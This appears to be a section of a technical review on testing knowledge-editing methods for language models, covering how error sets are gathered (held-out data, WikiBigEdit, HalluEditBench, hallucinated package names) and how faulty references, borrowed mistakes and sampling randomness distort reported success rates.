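In a sequential test, the editing method affects which mistakes come up later. Say the initial model gets questions 1 and 3 wrong in a stream of three. If correcting question 1 also fixes question 3, the method faces one mistake. If it breaks question 2 instead, the method faces three. In general,

mistakes met = initial mistakes − mistakes fixed before their turn + right answers broken before their turn.

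Huang and colleagues ran three methods on each whole edit set as one long stream and reported how many mistakes the model made. From that number and the size of the edit set, we can calculate the share of questions that the current model answered correctly when they arrived, before any correction.

| Method | Edits on FEVER | Right on arrival, FEVER | Edits on zsRE | Right on arrival, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
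| No editing | none (1,231 mistakes) | 88% | none (2,766 mistakes) | 48% |
| Transformer-Patcher | 998 | 90% | 2,308 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, with penalty | 1,250 | 88% | 2,821 | 47% |
| SERA | 1,588 | 85% | 3,558 | 33% |

All three methods had success rates of 99% or 100%. But on zsRE, a model edited with SERA got two thirds of new questions wrong, while an unedited model would have got only about half wrong. Many of the mistakes SERA fixed were ones it had caused. Success rate doesn't measure this, because each method is scored on its own list of mistakes, and a method that makes the model fail easy questions adds mistakes to its list that are easy to fix.

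The effect also appears in *Aging with GRACE*, where the number of edits on the same 931 court cases ranged from 381 to 780, depending on the method.

Transformer-Patcher made 17% to 19% fewer edits than there were initial mistakes. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that it fixes some mistakes before they happen, which must be right on balance. If the zsRE edit set contains several wordings of the same fact, part of the reduction on zsRE is just generalization to rewordings. The benefit did not carry over to the test set. After the full zsRE stream, Transformer-Patcher's test retention was 94.8%, against 97.4% for fine-tuning with the penalty, which had forgotten 86% of its corrections. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test questions are too different from the edit set to benefit, or that the model slightly overfits to the corrections.

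One remedy predates Transformer-Patcher. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, also streamed questions past a BART-base model and corrected it when it erred. Their task was reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question. They noticed that the share of errors fixed depends on which errors each method meets, so they reported it separately and left it out of their overall score. That score averages four measures on questions that are the same for every method:

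- accuracy on the original training data
- accuracy on earlier questions in the stream
- the share of incoming questions answered correctly on arrival
- accuracy on a held-out set drawn from the same sources as the stream

This affected the ranking. Among the methods that learned during the stream, plain fine-tuning had the lowest overall score, 61.6, even though it fixed 97% of the errors it met. The method with the highest score, 69.9, fixed 96%, the lowest share in that group.

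A tester could also collect the initial model's mistakes once and give every method the same list. Success rates would then be comparable, but some edits would be pointless by the time they came up, and newly broken answers would go uncorrected. Resetting the model after each edit removes the problem completely, but it no longer tests sequential editing. The on-arrival score seems the best option, since the tester can compute it without extra runs, from a stream that is needed anyway.

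### Ignorance and false belief

A wrong answer to a held-out question may reflect a false belief, which an edit has to overcome, or ignorance, where an edit only has to fill a gap. The error rate alone reveals little about which it is. The BERT model was wrong on 11.7% of the FEVER edit set, and it would average the same error rate if it guessed at random on 23.4% of the claims and knew the answers to the rest. Every FEVER mistake in the experiment could therefore, in principle, be an unlucky guess. The zsRE model missed 43% of the questions in its own training data, so many of its held-out errors probably come from facts that a model of its size had failed to learn.

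The data is also held out only from the last stage of training. BERT and BART had already been trained on large amounts of general text, and De Cao and colleagues, who used the same two architectures, describe their models as relying on knowledge from that earlier stage. That text could have included a held-out fact, stated correctly or incorrectly, so holding out data makes a model less likely to have learned the fact but doesn't guarantee that it hasn't.

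Errors can be sorted by whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and still answers wrongly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked models with 7 to 9 billion weights each question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times sampling with some randomness. If the right answer never appeared, they classed the model as lacking the knowledge. If it appeared every time, they classed the model as having the knowledge, then changed the prompt to test whether it would still answer wrongly. It did in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

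Adding an instruction to be factual fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2% of their other errors. An edit set that mixes both kinds of error therefore includes some mistakes that a better prompt would fix and others that need new information.

This sorting is still too coarse for editing. It puts a model that gives six different wrong capitals for Namibia in the same "lacks the knowledge" group as one that gives the same wrong capital six times, although only the repeated answer looks like a false belief. *HACK* (2025) comes closer to what is needed because it sorts wrong answers by the model's certainty as well as its knowledge. A tester with a held-out edit set could do something similar by sampling several answers to each question before the first edit, then reporting edit success separately for scattered and consistent errors.

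More capable models may make a different kind of error. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had stored a fact by showing them a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when asked directly and in reverse, in different wordings, without reasoning first. Their typical factual error is thus a failure to recall a fact they have stored. Letting them reason first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. A test built on facts BART-base never learned is weak evidence of whether editing would help with these recall failures.

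Few researchers check for this, even outside model editing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited 91 papers on hallucination, meaning false output from language models. About 15% concluded that the model needed external knowledge, and most of those never tested whether the error went away with a different wording, instruction or way of generating the answer.

### Training the initial model

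This procedure requires the tester to train the model. That is easy for BERT-base and BART-base, which took De Cao and colleagues about ten minutes and three hours, respectively, on four graphics cards. Training the original LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 much faster cards and cost over $2.4 million, according to *Aging with GRACE*. Almost no one could afford a run like that just to hold out a few thousand facts for testing an editing method.

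A tester can instead take a large pretrained model and hold out data only from a final round of fine-tuning, as Huang and colleagues did at a small scale. This is feasible, but the resulting mistakes are those of the tester's fine-tuned model, not the model people use. Simhi and colleagues found that different models err on different questions, so the mistakes can't be reused to test other models, and each new model needs its own fine-tuning run and search for mistakes.

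Access to training data can also give some methods an advantage they would lose in practice. Transformer-Patcher draws its 40,000 stored examples from the same training set that the tester later samples to measure training retention, though the samples don't overlap. Huang and colleagues saw only slight drops when they used 5,000 instead. But training data is often proprietary or too large to handle, as *Aging with GRACE* points out, and someone repairing a released model may not have even 5,000 training examples. GRACE needs only the mistake and the right answer.

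## Collecting mistakes from a language model that is already trained

Holding out part of the training data suits a model that a tester can train in an afternoon. A large language model is expensive to train, and it is also hard to remove a single fact from its training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (cited in Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*). In that much text, a fact such as the capital of Namibia may appear in thousands of sentences, and the tester would have to find and delete every one, including those that only imply it.

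So testers instead start with a trained model, ask it many questions with known answers, and keep the ones it gets wrong. This requires no access to the training data, and the mistakes come from a model that people actually use. However, testers can't control why the model is wrong.

### Which questions to ask

Hase and colleagues object that most editing tests turn true outputs false, but they also explain why testing on real errors takes work. Models err on different questions, so a benchmark's makers have to specify which errors they want to fix and which models they expect to make them. Models also keep getting more knowledgeable, so their remaining errors are on harder questions. The paper's example is graduate-level science, where few people can supply the right answer and fewer still can work out which other facts should change with it.

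This second point conflates two kinds of difficulty. A question can be hard because answering it takes expertise, or because hardly anyone has written the answer down. Llama 3 8B gets the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago wrong, but that question is hard only in the second sense, since anyone can look up the answer. Thede and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found that accuracy was lower on facts whose subjects and objects appear less often in a large sample of training text. Wikipedia page views, another measure of obscurity, showed no consistent pattern. Databases list millions of obscure facts, so errors in models of this size are easy to find.

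Simple questions can still expose errors in much stronger models, at least when the models answer without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues found such recall failures in GPT-5 and Gemini 3. But errors on well-known facts, like the capital of Namibia, have become scarce, so an error set for a modern model probably contains mostly obscure facts.

Each question also needs exactly one right answer. A CounterFact prompt about Tom Hanks's profession treats "actor" as the only true completion, though Hase and colleagues counted 13 professions in a Google search. This does limited harm in a counterfactual test, because the edit target is false anyway. But an error set would count "producer" as a mistake, and the editing method would then have to change an answer that was already right.

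### Facts newer than the model

Hase and colleagues suggest two ways to get errors without searching for them. The first is to ask a model about events that happened after its training text ends. For example, a model trained on text up to 2023 should make errors on questions about the events of 2024, because its training text can't include reports of them.

Thede and colleagues' benchmark, WikiBigEdit, is a large collection of such questions. They compare each copy of Wikidata with the previous one. New or changed triples become edit requests, and unchanged triples supply locality questions. They discard triples containing names in non-Roman characters or names longer than five words, and triples whose subject and relation have several objects. GPT-3.5 turns the remaining triples into questions. GPT-4o-mini then writes two more versions of each question, one plainly reworded and one in the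 voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Eight intervals between February and July 2024 yielded 506,035 questions.

The five models left 82% of these questions unsolved. The other 18%, or about 91,000 questions, needed no correction, probably mainly because a change in Wikidata need not reflect a change in the world. For example, the questions cover the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in 1131, and the continent Krasnodar is in. Most of the 10,409 questions with a date attached concern recent events, but many concern older ones. All five models did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on earlier facts. A recent date therefore makes an error more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a tester still has to ask the model.

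Such a set also goes out of date as new models are trained. The training data of a 2026 model may include every fact in WikiBigEdit, so it matters that the extraction is automatic and can produce newer questions.

Hase and colleagues doubt that new facts are representative of the errors people most want to fix, especially old facts that a model has learned incorrectly. This doubt seems right, though new facts vary. An edit that adds the director of a film released last month fills a gap. An edit that names a company's new chief executive has to replace an answer that was right when the training text was written. This second case is close to a counterfactual edit, because the old answer has plenty of support in the training text and the new one has none. Neither case is much like a misconception such as confusing two people with similar names. Success on new facts is therefore good evidence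 that a method can keep a model up to date, but weaker evidence that it can repair misconceptions.

The specialised methods failed on WikiBigEdit in sequential editing. On Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps edited copies of some weights in a side memory and was designed for long sequences, had fallen back to the unedited model's accuracy by 10,000 edits. Retrieval worked best. Thede and colleagues stored every question with its answer and added the two most similar entries to the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the edited questions, 79% on the plain rewordings and 66% on the versions in character, but answering took up to twice as long.

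Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them, also did better than the specialised methods. Yang and colleagues later tested edits to Llama 3 8B on a random sample of 3,000 WikiBigEdit questions. Their own version of fine-tuning had a success rate of 98.9%, against 64.7% for AlphaEdit and 10.8% for MEMIT. If an unedited model already answers about 18% of the questions correctly, MEMIT left the model worse than no editing would have.

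### Errors planted on purpose

The other approach is to give a model errors deliberately and then correct them. A tester could fine-tune a model until it names Nairobi as the capital of Namibia, then use an editing method to restore Windhoek. The tester can plant the same errors in every model and control how often each one appears in the fine-tuning data. The original model also provides a reference for a perfect repair, which naturally occurring errors lack.

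Hase and colleagues worry that the results could depend too much on how the tester induced the errors. Brief fine-tuning probably leaves most of what the model knew about Windhoek in place, so an edit might succeed by undoing a shallow, recent change. A model that learned a mistake from thousands of web pages may have no right answer to recover. A tester could check for this problem by repeating the false statement more often in some models' training than in others'. If edits succeeded less often as repetitions increased, tests on briefly trained errors would be a poor guide to how well edits correct more deeply learned ones.

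In their own experiments, they gain more control by training a model from scratch on generated sentences about a small world of Wikidata entities. They then know exactly what the model has read, but no one would want to repair such a model.

### HalluEditBench

The remaining option is to ask the model questions and collect its mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* to build HalluEditBench. They are not the group behind Transformer-Patcher.

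1. Retrieve 143,557 triples from Wikidata, on 26 topics in nine domains such as art, business, geography and health.
2. Remove every subject and relation with more than one object. Canada has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece, for example, so a question about that relation has no single right answer.
3. Turn each remaining triple into a question by rule, with the object as the right answer.
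4. Put the questions to a model and keep those it gets wrong.
5. Sample about 2,000 of the errors, covering all the topics.

They repeated steps 4 and 5 for three models, all in versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12,619 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13,210 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 14,366 |

That is one error for every 10 to 11 triples retrieved, a useful figure for planning a similar search. It isn't an error rate, because step 2 removed some of the triples before the models were tested. Llama 3 made slightly more errors than its predecessor, although it is generally the stronger model. Many of these facts may be too obscure for the extra training to have helped, or the answer matching in step 4 may have treated the two models' phrasing differently.

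The accuracy of Step 2 depends on how complete Wikidata is. For a question about who founded Fiat, the benchmark accepts only Giovanni Agnelli, though he was one of several founders. Llama 3's answer, "Vincenzo", would be wrong even if the benchmark accepted all of them, but if a model had named one of Agnelli's partners, its correct answer would have been recorded as an error.

GPT-4o wrote the follow-up questions for each error, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. Llama 3 had given the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago as "Pierreport Hill", and the follow-up questions for that error include the following.

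| Measure | Test | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The original question | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization: rewording | What is the name of the country's highest peak? | El Cerro del Aripo |
| Generalization: yes | Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point? | Yes |
| Generalization: no | Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point? | No |
| Generalization: multiple choice | Kilimanjaro, Everest, El Cerro del Aripo or Pierrepont Hill? | El Cerro del Aripo |
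| Generalization: reversed | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Trinidad and Tobago |
| Portability | In which mountain range is the country's highest point? | Northern Range |
| Locality | What is the country's capital? | Whatever the model answered before the edit |
| Robustness | Your answer was wrong. Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point? | Yes |

The portability questions continue up to six steps, each building on the one before. The older benchmarks do not measure robustness. To measure it, the tester repeats the challenge for ten turns and records how often the model still answers "yes". The locality questions are about the edited subject, whereas CounterFact's neighbors are other subjects that share its true object.

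A model's success rate on the original questions is zero before editing, because they are all questions it got wrong. Its scores on the other measures can be above zero, so Huang, Chen and colleagues also report generalization and portability for the unedited models. The Transformer-Patcher experiment had no such baseline for its rewordings.

### How much the older benchmarks overstated

To show why the filter was needed, Huang, Chen and colleagues scored Llama 2 7B on three existing datasets before and after editing. Two of these were WikiData_recent, which contains recently changed facts, and WikiBio, which contains sentences that correct another model's mistakes in short biographies.

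| Accuracy (%) | WikiData_recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 47.40 | 37.49 | 61.35 |
| FT-L | 56.30 | 53.82 | 66.70 |
| MEMIT | 97.10 | 95.86 | 94.68 |
| ROME | 97.37 | 96.86 | 95.91 |
| FT-M | 100.00 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| LoRA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

FT-L and FT-M both fine-tune one feed-forward layer. FT-L also limits how far the weights can move and trains on the model's prediction at a single position, while FT-M trains on the whole target answer.

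The first row changes how the others read. Suppose for a moment that the scores count whole answers. A method that raises accuracy from b to a has then corrected at least

(a − b) / (100 − b)

of the answers that were wrong, and exactly that share if it broke none of the right ones. For FT-L on WikiBio this gives (66.70 − 61.35) / 38.65, or 14%. A score of 67% looks mediocre, but nearly all of it was there before the edit.

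On HalluEditBench, FT-M's success rate falls to about 60% for Llama 2 and Mistral, and MEMIT's drops similarly. Huang, Chen and colleagues conclude that scores on the older sets can be unreliable, because nobody had checked that the model was wrong before the edit. Their conclusion is sound, but the missing check can't explain FT-M's drop. A method that scores 100% on a set has corrected every mistake the model made there, even if the model already answered many of the other questions correctly.

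Either the new questions are harder or the scoring is different. The WikiBio row suggests that scoring explains much of the difference. No unedited model would reproduce 61% of those sentences word for word, so the older scores must include credit for partly correct answers, as teacher forcing with token-by-token scoring does. This would fit the results in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which introduced the edit set QAEdit. The paper found success rates of 38.5% where earlier work had reported 96.8%, and identified teacher forcing as the most serious cause.

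### Seven editing methods on real errors

Besides the five methods in the table above, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested GRACE and ICE, which states the new fact in the prompt. They report most scores in charts and rounded figures, so the rankings are more informative than any single number.

From lowest to highest success rate, the methods generally ranked FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, ICE and GRACE. ICE and GRACE leave the model's original weights unchanged. The test also suits them particularly well, because ICE puts the answer directly before the question and GRACE is tested on exactly the question under which it stored the correction.

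**Generalization.** The unedited models already passed some of these tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues infer that whether a model gives a false answer depends on how the tester phrases the question. That is surely true, but guessing also explains some of the passes. A model that says "yes" to everything passes every question whose correct answer is "yes", and a model that can rule out Everest and Kilimanjaro has an even chance on the multiple-choice question. Only ICE clearly raised the scores after editing. The other methods raised them little or lowered them, and GRACE lowered them on every type of question.

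GRACE leaves the model's answer unchanged if a question falls outside the radius of every stored entry. Where it scores below the unedited model on rewordings, it must therefore have intervened and steered the model to wrong answers. Its locality scores, the lowest of all on Llama 2, fit this explanation. The stored corrections seem to have applied too widely in this experiment, possibly because of the radius or layer chosen rather than a flaw in the idea behind GRACE.

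**Portability.** ICE again brought a marginal improvement at best, and most other methods did worse than no editing. The unedited models answered some questions of two to six steps correctly even though they had missed the first step, which Huang, Chen and colleagues attributed to memorized answers. A simpler reason may be that some questions can be answered without the first step. The four-step question in the example comes down to naming the capital of the island where the highest point lies. The answer is Port of Spain, which is also the country's capital, so a model can get it right without knowing the highest point, and questions like this one can't show whether an edit has spread.

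Locality is the share of answers to questions about the same subject that stay unchanged after an edit. FT-M, which was near the bottom on success, had the highest locality on Llama 2 and Mistral, with about 80% on Mistral. ICE reached 60% on Llama 3. Every other method scored below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral. The ranking also depended heavily on the model. LoRA was second best on Llama 2 and second worst on Mistral. In the business domain, FT-L scored about 60% on Llama 2 but almost zero on Mistral.

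In the robustness test on Llama 2, the corrections from every method failed soon after the tester began to object. On the other two models, corrections made with ROME and MEMIT remained almost stable through all ten turns, while ICE and GRACE did poorly. ICE's poor result is plausible, since a model may well disregard a sentence in its prompt when the next message contradicts it. But the right answer to the robustness question is always "yes", so an edit that made the model more agreeable would also raise the score. Adding challenges whose right answer is "no" would help show whether a high score reflects robustness or agreeableness.

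No method did well on every measure. GRACE had the highest success rate at correcting errors, but a method's success rate did not predict its generalization or locality.

### One list for several models

Each of the three models in HalluEditBench has its own list of errors, as Hase and colleagues would want, but this means a difference between two models may come from the models or from their lists. A gap as large as FT-L's in the business domain can hardly be due to the questions alone, but a gap of a few points could be.

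A tester who needs one list of questions for several models can keep only the questions that every model misses. This makes the models easier to compare, because they are all tested on the same questions. The tester would still need to check any new model, because it may answer some of the questions correctly.

The common list has a less obvious cost: it concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, models that know the truth will all appear to fail, and the question will survive the filter however many models the tester adds. Suppose that 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, that every model fails those questions, and that each model misses 40% of the others. In one model's list, the share of bad questions is

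0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4) ≈ 5%.

If three models make their errors independently, the share in the list common to all three is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4³) ≈ 24%.

Real models tend to miss the same obscure facts, so the true effect would be smaller but in the same direction. The common list also leans towards the most obscure questions. It seems better to keep a separate list for each model and also report results on the shared questions.

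### Invented package names

Filtering by failure also works for errors that don't have the form of a triple. When programmers ask language models which software packages to use for a task, the models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for people or coding agents to install the package. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, collected such errors from three open models and tried to correct them by editing the models.

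One study started from an existing set of programming tasks based on descriptions of popular Python packages. The researchers gave each model every task five times, with some randomness, and looked up every package it recommended in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A package counted as real only if it had a release before the model's training text ended. They kept a task if at least three of the five answers contained an invented package. This left 741 tasks for DeepSeekCoder, 609 for Qwen3 and 1,134 for Llama 3.1. For each model, they set aside four groups of 50 tasks, edited a fresh copy of the model on each group, and used the remaining tasks to test whether the correction carried over.

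Asking five times shows whether a mistake is recurring or occasional, which a single answer can't do. But the answers used to select tasks overstate how often the model makes the mistake on them. If a model invented a package in exactly half of its answers to every task, half of the tasks would pass the filter by chance, and 69% of the answers collected for those tasks would contain an invented package. New answers from the same model would bring the figure back to 50% without any editing. A tester who selects errors this way should therefore draw new answers from the unedited model for the baseline.

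Each edit request in this study consists of a task, the real packages the model gave in its answer and the invented ones, so it has no single target. For example, when asked for tools to work with a European weather centre's software, Llama 3.1 gave the real packages cffi and iris and the invented ecmwfr and pyeawr. The editing method, BOUND, first estimates which weight matrices most affect the model's preference for invented names over real ones. It then adds LoRA matrices to the top five and trains these added matrices to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on related prompts.

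On average over the three models, the share of recommended packages that were invented fell from 44.6% to 9.0% on the edited tasks and from 44.2% to 15.3% on the others. The comparison with other methods shows why that share isn't enough by itself. These are the results for Llama 3.1 on tasks not used for editing:

| Method | Answers with an invented package | Packages that are invented | Answers with a real package |
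|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 83.7% | 43.0% | 81.8% |
| BOUND | 40.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| ROME | 15.9% | 43.3% | 1.5% |
| MEMIT | 73.9% | 38.7% | 83.0% |
| DINM | 3.9% | 5.9% | 25.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.9% | 35.5% | 82.7% |

The model edited with ROME almost stopped naming packages, so it did far better than BOUND in the first column even though it invented the same share of those it still named. DINM, a method designed to make models less toxic, had a milder form of the same problem. BOUND depends on its training objectives to avoid this. When Liu and colleagues removed the objective that reinforces real names, the share of answers with a real package fell from 82% to 15% on average.

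The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROME and MEMIT, which are designed to take a subject and a short answer. Liu and colleagues had to give them a whole task description and a list of packages instead. ROME and MEMIT's poor results show that methods designed for triples don't transfer easily to this kind of error, but they are weak evidence of how well the two methods correct facts.

BOUND's correction partly carried over to related uses. After editing, the share of invented packages was 34.0% lower in installation commands and 12.8% lower in full programs. Scores on a standard programming test mostly changed by less than two percentage points. However, the three package measures don't cover whether a package suits the task, so a model that recommended NumPy for everything would get a perfect score.

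## Checking that a recorded mistake is real and belongs to the model

An answer usually enters an error set because it failed to match a reference answer once. That can happen even when the model has the fact right. The reference answer may be wrong, the failed answer may have come from a different model, or the model may usually answer correctly but have failed on that attempt. Even when the mistake is real and belongs to the model, the model may lack the fact, have learned a false one, or have learned one that is now outdated, and these cases call for different edits.

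### Faulty reference answers

Accepting more answers would fix a question with several right answers, such as CounterFact's question about Tom Hanks's profession, but not a vague claim. Hase and colleagues found that zsRE labels the claim "Los Angeles is known for its food" as "false". Another dataset used in editing research labels as "true" the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, though its truth depends on, for example, whether vacations count as an expense. Hase and colleagues argue that a model should dispute that such claims are simply true or false. A tester who scores that reply against the label will record an error, and the edit will then train the model to drop a reasonable qualification.

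If the model gives the same "wrong" answer every time and other models give it too, the reference answer may be faulty. Common misconceptions produce the same pattern, so someone has to check the answer against a source.

To deal with this problem, Calderon and colleagues put each question to a model with web search and rejected it if the search returned several answers or the question needed clarifying. If any question about a fact failed, they dropped the fact. This left about 2,200 of the 5,000 candidate facts, and a final check by hand removed fewer than 2% of those. The filter probably rejected many sound questions, but that is acceptable when building an error set, because there are many obscure facts to draw on.

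The way a tester matches answers can also create errors. Simhi and colleagues looked for the exact reference answer in the first five tokens, so a correct answer worded differently would count as a failure. Calderon and colleagues used a model as the grader and gave it a separate label for answers that are right but more or less detailed than the reference. They left these answers out of the score, along with those the grader couldn't judge. The two groups made up under 5% of responses, and a second grader from another company agreed with the first on 98.2% of its labels. An error set should also leave out answers that differ from the reference only in detail, because changing "1941" to "October 2, 1941" doesn't correct a mistake.

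### Mistakes borrowed from another model

*Aging with GRACE* criticises tests built on synthetic edits and proposes to correct "authentic mistakes made by models". But one of its three benchmarks uses GPT-3's mistakes to edit a different model.

The mistakes come from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a study of how to detect false statements in a model's output. For the study, a version of GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, and people judged the accuracy of each of the 1,908 sentences.

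| Label | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Major inaccuracy | 761 |
| Minor inaccuracy | 631 |
| Accurate | 516 |

Some of these labels are close calls. Two people judged 201 of the sentences, and they agreed only moderately on the three labels, though better on whether a sentence was accurate or not. When the two people disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

The 1,392 inaccurate sentences became GRACE's edit requests. The input is GPT-3's passage up to the inaccurate sentence, and the edit target is the sentence at the same position in the real Wikipedia article. If GPT-3's third sentence about Bon Jovi is false, the target is the third sentence of Wikipedia's article, which the edited model should now write after GPT-3's first two. (The main text of *Aging with GRACE* counts 592 accurate sentences, but its appendix gives 516, which matches the source.)

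Pairing sentences by position can produce a target that doesn't correct the mistake. If GPT-3's third sentence gives the wrong birthplace and Wikipedia's third sentence is about record sales, the edit teaches the model about record sales but doesn't correct the birthplace.

The input often contains errors too, because 73% of GPT-3's sentences were inaccurate and the earlier ones stay in the prompt. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) planted a false statement among true ones and then asked about it. Nearly all the standard transformer models they tested repeated the falsehood at least 94% of the time, even when they had answered correctly without the text. Their prompts asked for answers based only on the text, so the figure overstates how often this would happen in a biography. Still, a model that adds a false sentence to a false passage may just be following its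 prompt.

The larger problem is that the mistakes may not belong to the model being edited. The GRACE researchers would have preferred to edit GPT-3, but it was proprietary and too large, so they used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They measured its performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. GPT2-XL assigned low probability to all the biography sentences, including the accurate ones, so the researchers fine-tuned it on the accurate ones mixed with some ordinary web text. After that, its perplexity was 8.7 on the accurate sentences and 132.7 on the edit targets, which they took as a sign that it needed editing.

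That gap is weak evidence of a mistake. The fine-tuning data included the accurate sentences but not the targets, so a gap would probably have appeared whatever GPT2-XL had learned about the subjects. The 132.7 shows that the model was unlikely to write Wikipedia's sentence, but not that it would have written GPT-3's false sentence or any other false one.

One model is also a poor guide to another's mistakes. Manakul and colleagues were noticeably worse at spotting GPT-3's errors when they used LLaMA's token probabilities instead of GPT-3's own. The remedy is to check biographies written by the model under test. Checking them took a lot of human labor in 2023, but a model with web search could now do much of it.

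Researchers still use the borrowed set. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test the SoLA method on GPT2-XL. The paper's results table seems to have two headings swapped, because it lists a perplexity of 15.15 on the edits and 1.01 on ordinary text, which no language model could predict that well. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 of the items to edit Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are much newer than GPT-3. After 600 edits, Llama 3 had a perplexity of 1.14 on the targets. This is good evidence that the method can make a model reproduce long, specified sentences, but little evidence that it corrects Llama's mistakes, because the comparison doesn't include what Llama would have written before the edits.

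GRACE's question-answering benchmark tests the edited model on its own answers, but the procedure seems to have edited the model for every question, whether or not the current model had it wrong. The benchmark takes 200 zsRE questions in five wordings each, which makes 1,000 possible edits to a small T5 model. Every method compared made exactly 1,000 edits, even though the unedited model already scored 0.31 for word overlap with the right answers, and a working edit to the first wording should have made some of the other four unnecessary.

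### Mistakes that depend on chance or wording

Language models often generate text with some randomness, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 40% of the time. A tester who asks it once has a 60% chance of recording a mistake. If the tester then applies an editing method that does nothing and asks again, there is a 40% chance that the model will answer correctly and the method will appear to have fixed the mistake.

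Requiring several failures in a row keeps most such questions out. With five independent tries, this one gets in with probability

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%.

An example with 1,000 questions shows the effect on a whole error set. The model always gets 500 of them wrong and answers each of the other 500 correctly 40% of the time.

| | One failure required | Five failures required |
|---|---|---|
| Always-wrong questions admitted | 500 | 500 |
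| Sometimes-right questions admitted | 300 | 39 |
| Unedited model's score when asked again | 15% | 3% |

The stricter rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the tester can't know the true mix of questions in advance. So, as with the invented package names, the tester needs to retest the unedited model on fresh tries as a control, using the same prompts and the same amount of randomness as for the edited model.

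Some recent papers report scores for the unedited model. In Eskandar and colleagues' test on texts about newly prominent people and things, GRACE scored 0.56 on the edited items after 75 edits to GPT-J, the same as the unedited model. *HiEdit* (2026) also reports its models' scores before editing, for 8,000 edits drawn from zsRE and CounterFact.

Many testers avoid randomness by always taking the model's most probable answer. The same prompt then produces the same mistake every time, but the result still depends on the prompt. In one of Simhi and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for entirely factual answers. Mistral 7B similarly changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

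Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions in 104 statistical tests, and found no significant effect. This seems to contradict the idea that wording matters, but they varied only the question, whereas Simhi and colleagues varied the text around it. They also compared overall performance, which can stay level while some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. An error set is a list of individual questions, so stable averages do little to show that the same mistakes would recur under different wording. It is safer to select mistakes with several prompts and keep other prompts back for the test.

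How strict the check should be depends on its purpose. Calderon and colleagues count a model as able to answer a question only if it is right in more than half of eight tries. Our example question, which the model answers correctly 40% of the time, would fail that standard 83% of the time. That is sensible if the aim is to measure reliability, but an error set built with the same rule would include many questions the model often gets right. Requiring five straight failures excludes occasional mistakes, which also affect users, so results from such a set apply only to persistent mistakes.

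### False belief, ignorance and outdated facts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that a correctness score doesn't distinguish a confident error from a hesitant guess. For editing, it helps to separate three kinds of fault, each of which should produce different evidence.

| Fault | Repeated answers | Probability of the answer | Comparison with dated facts |
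|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The same wrong answer | High | The answer was never right |
| Ignorance | Various wrong answers | Low | No consistent match |
| Outdated fact | The same old answer | High | The answer was right until a known date |

Manakul and colleagues explain the first two traces with an example. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the model has little information to use, so it spreads the probability over many words and is likely to pick a wrong one. When they ranked GPT-3's sentences by token probability to find the inaccurate ones, the average precision was 83%, against 73% for a random order. This improvement is modest, so a low probability is only weak evidence of guessing. Comparing each passage with 20 new samples from GPT-3 worked considerably better, but looking for disagreement between samples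 would tend to miss a false claim that the model repeats every time.

Probabilities are harder to interpret in chat models. Hase and colleagues note that a model could express 80% confidence in an album title by giving the title a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability near 100% to a statement that it is 80% sure of the title. Training on human feedback encourages models to state their confidence in words and can make the raw probabilities less reliable. For such models it makes sense to record both the title's probability and the stated confidence.

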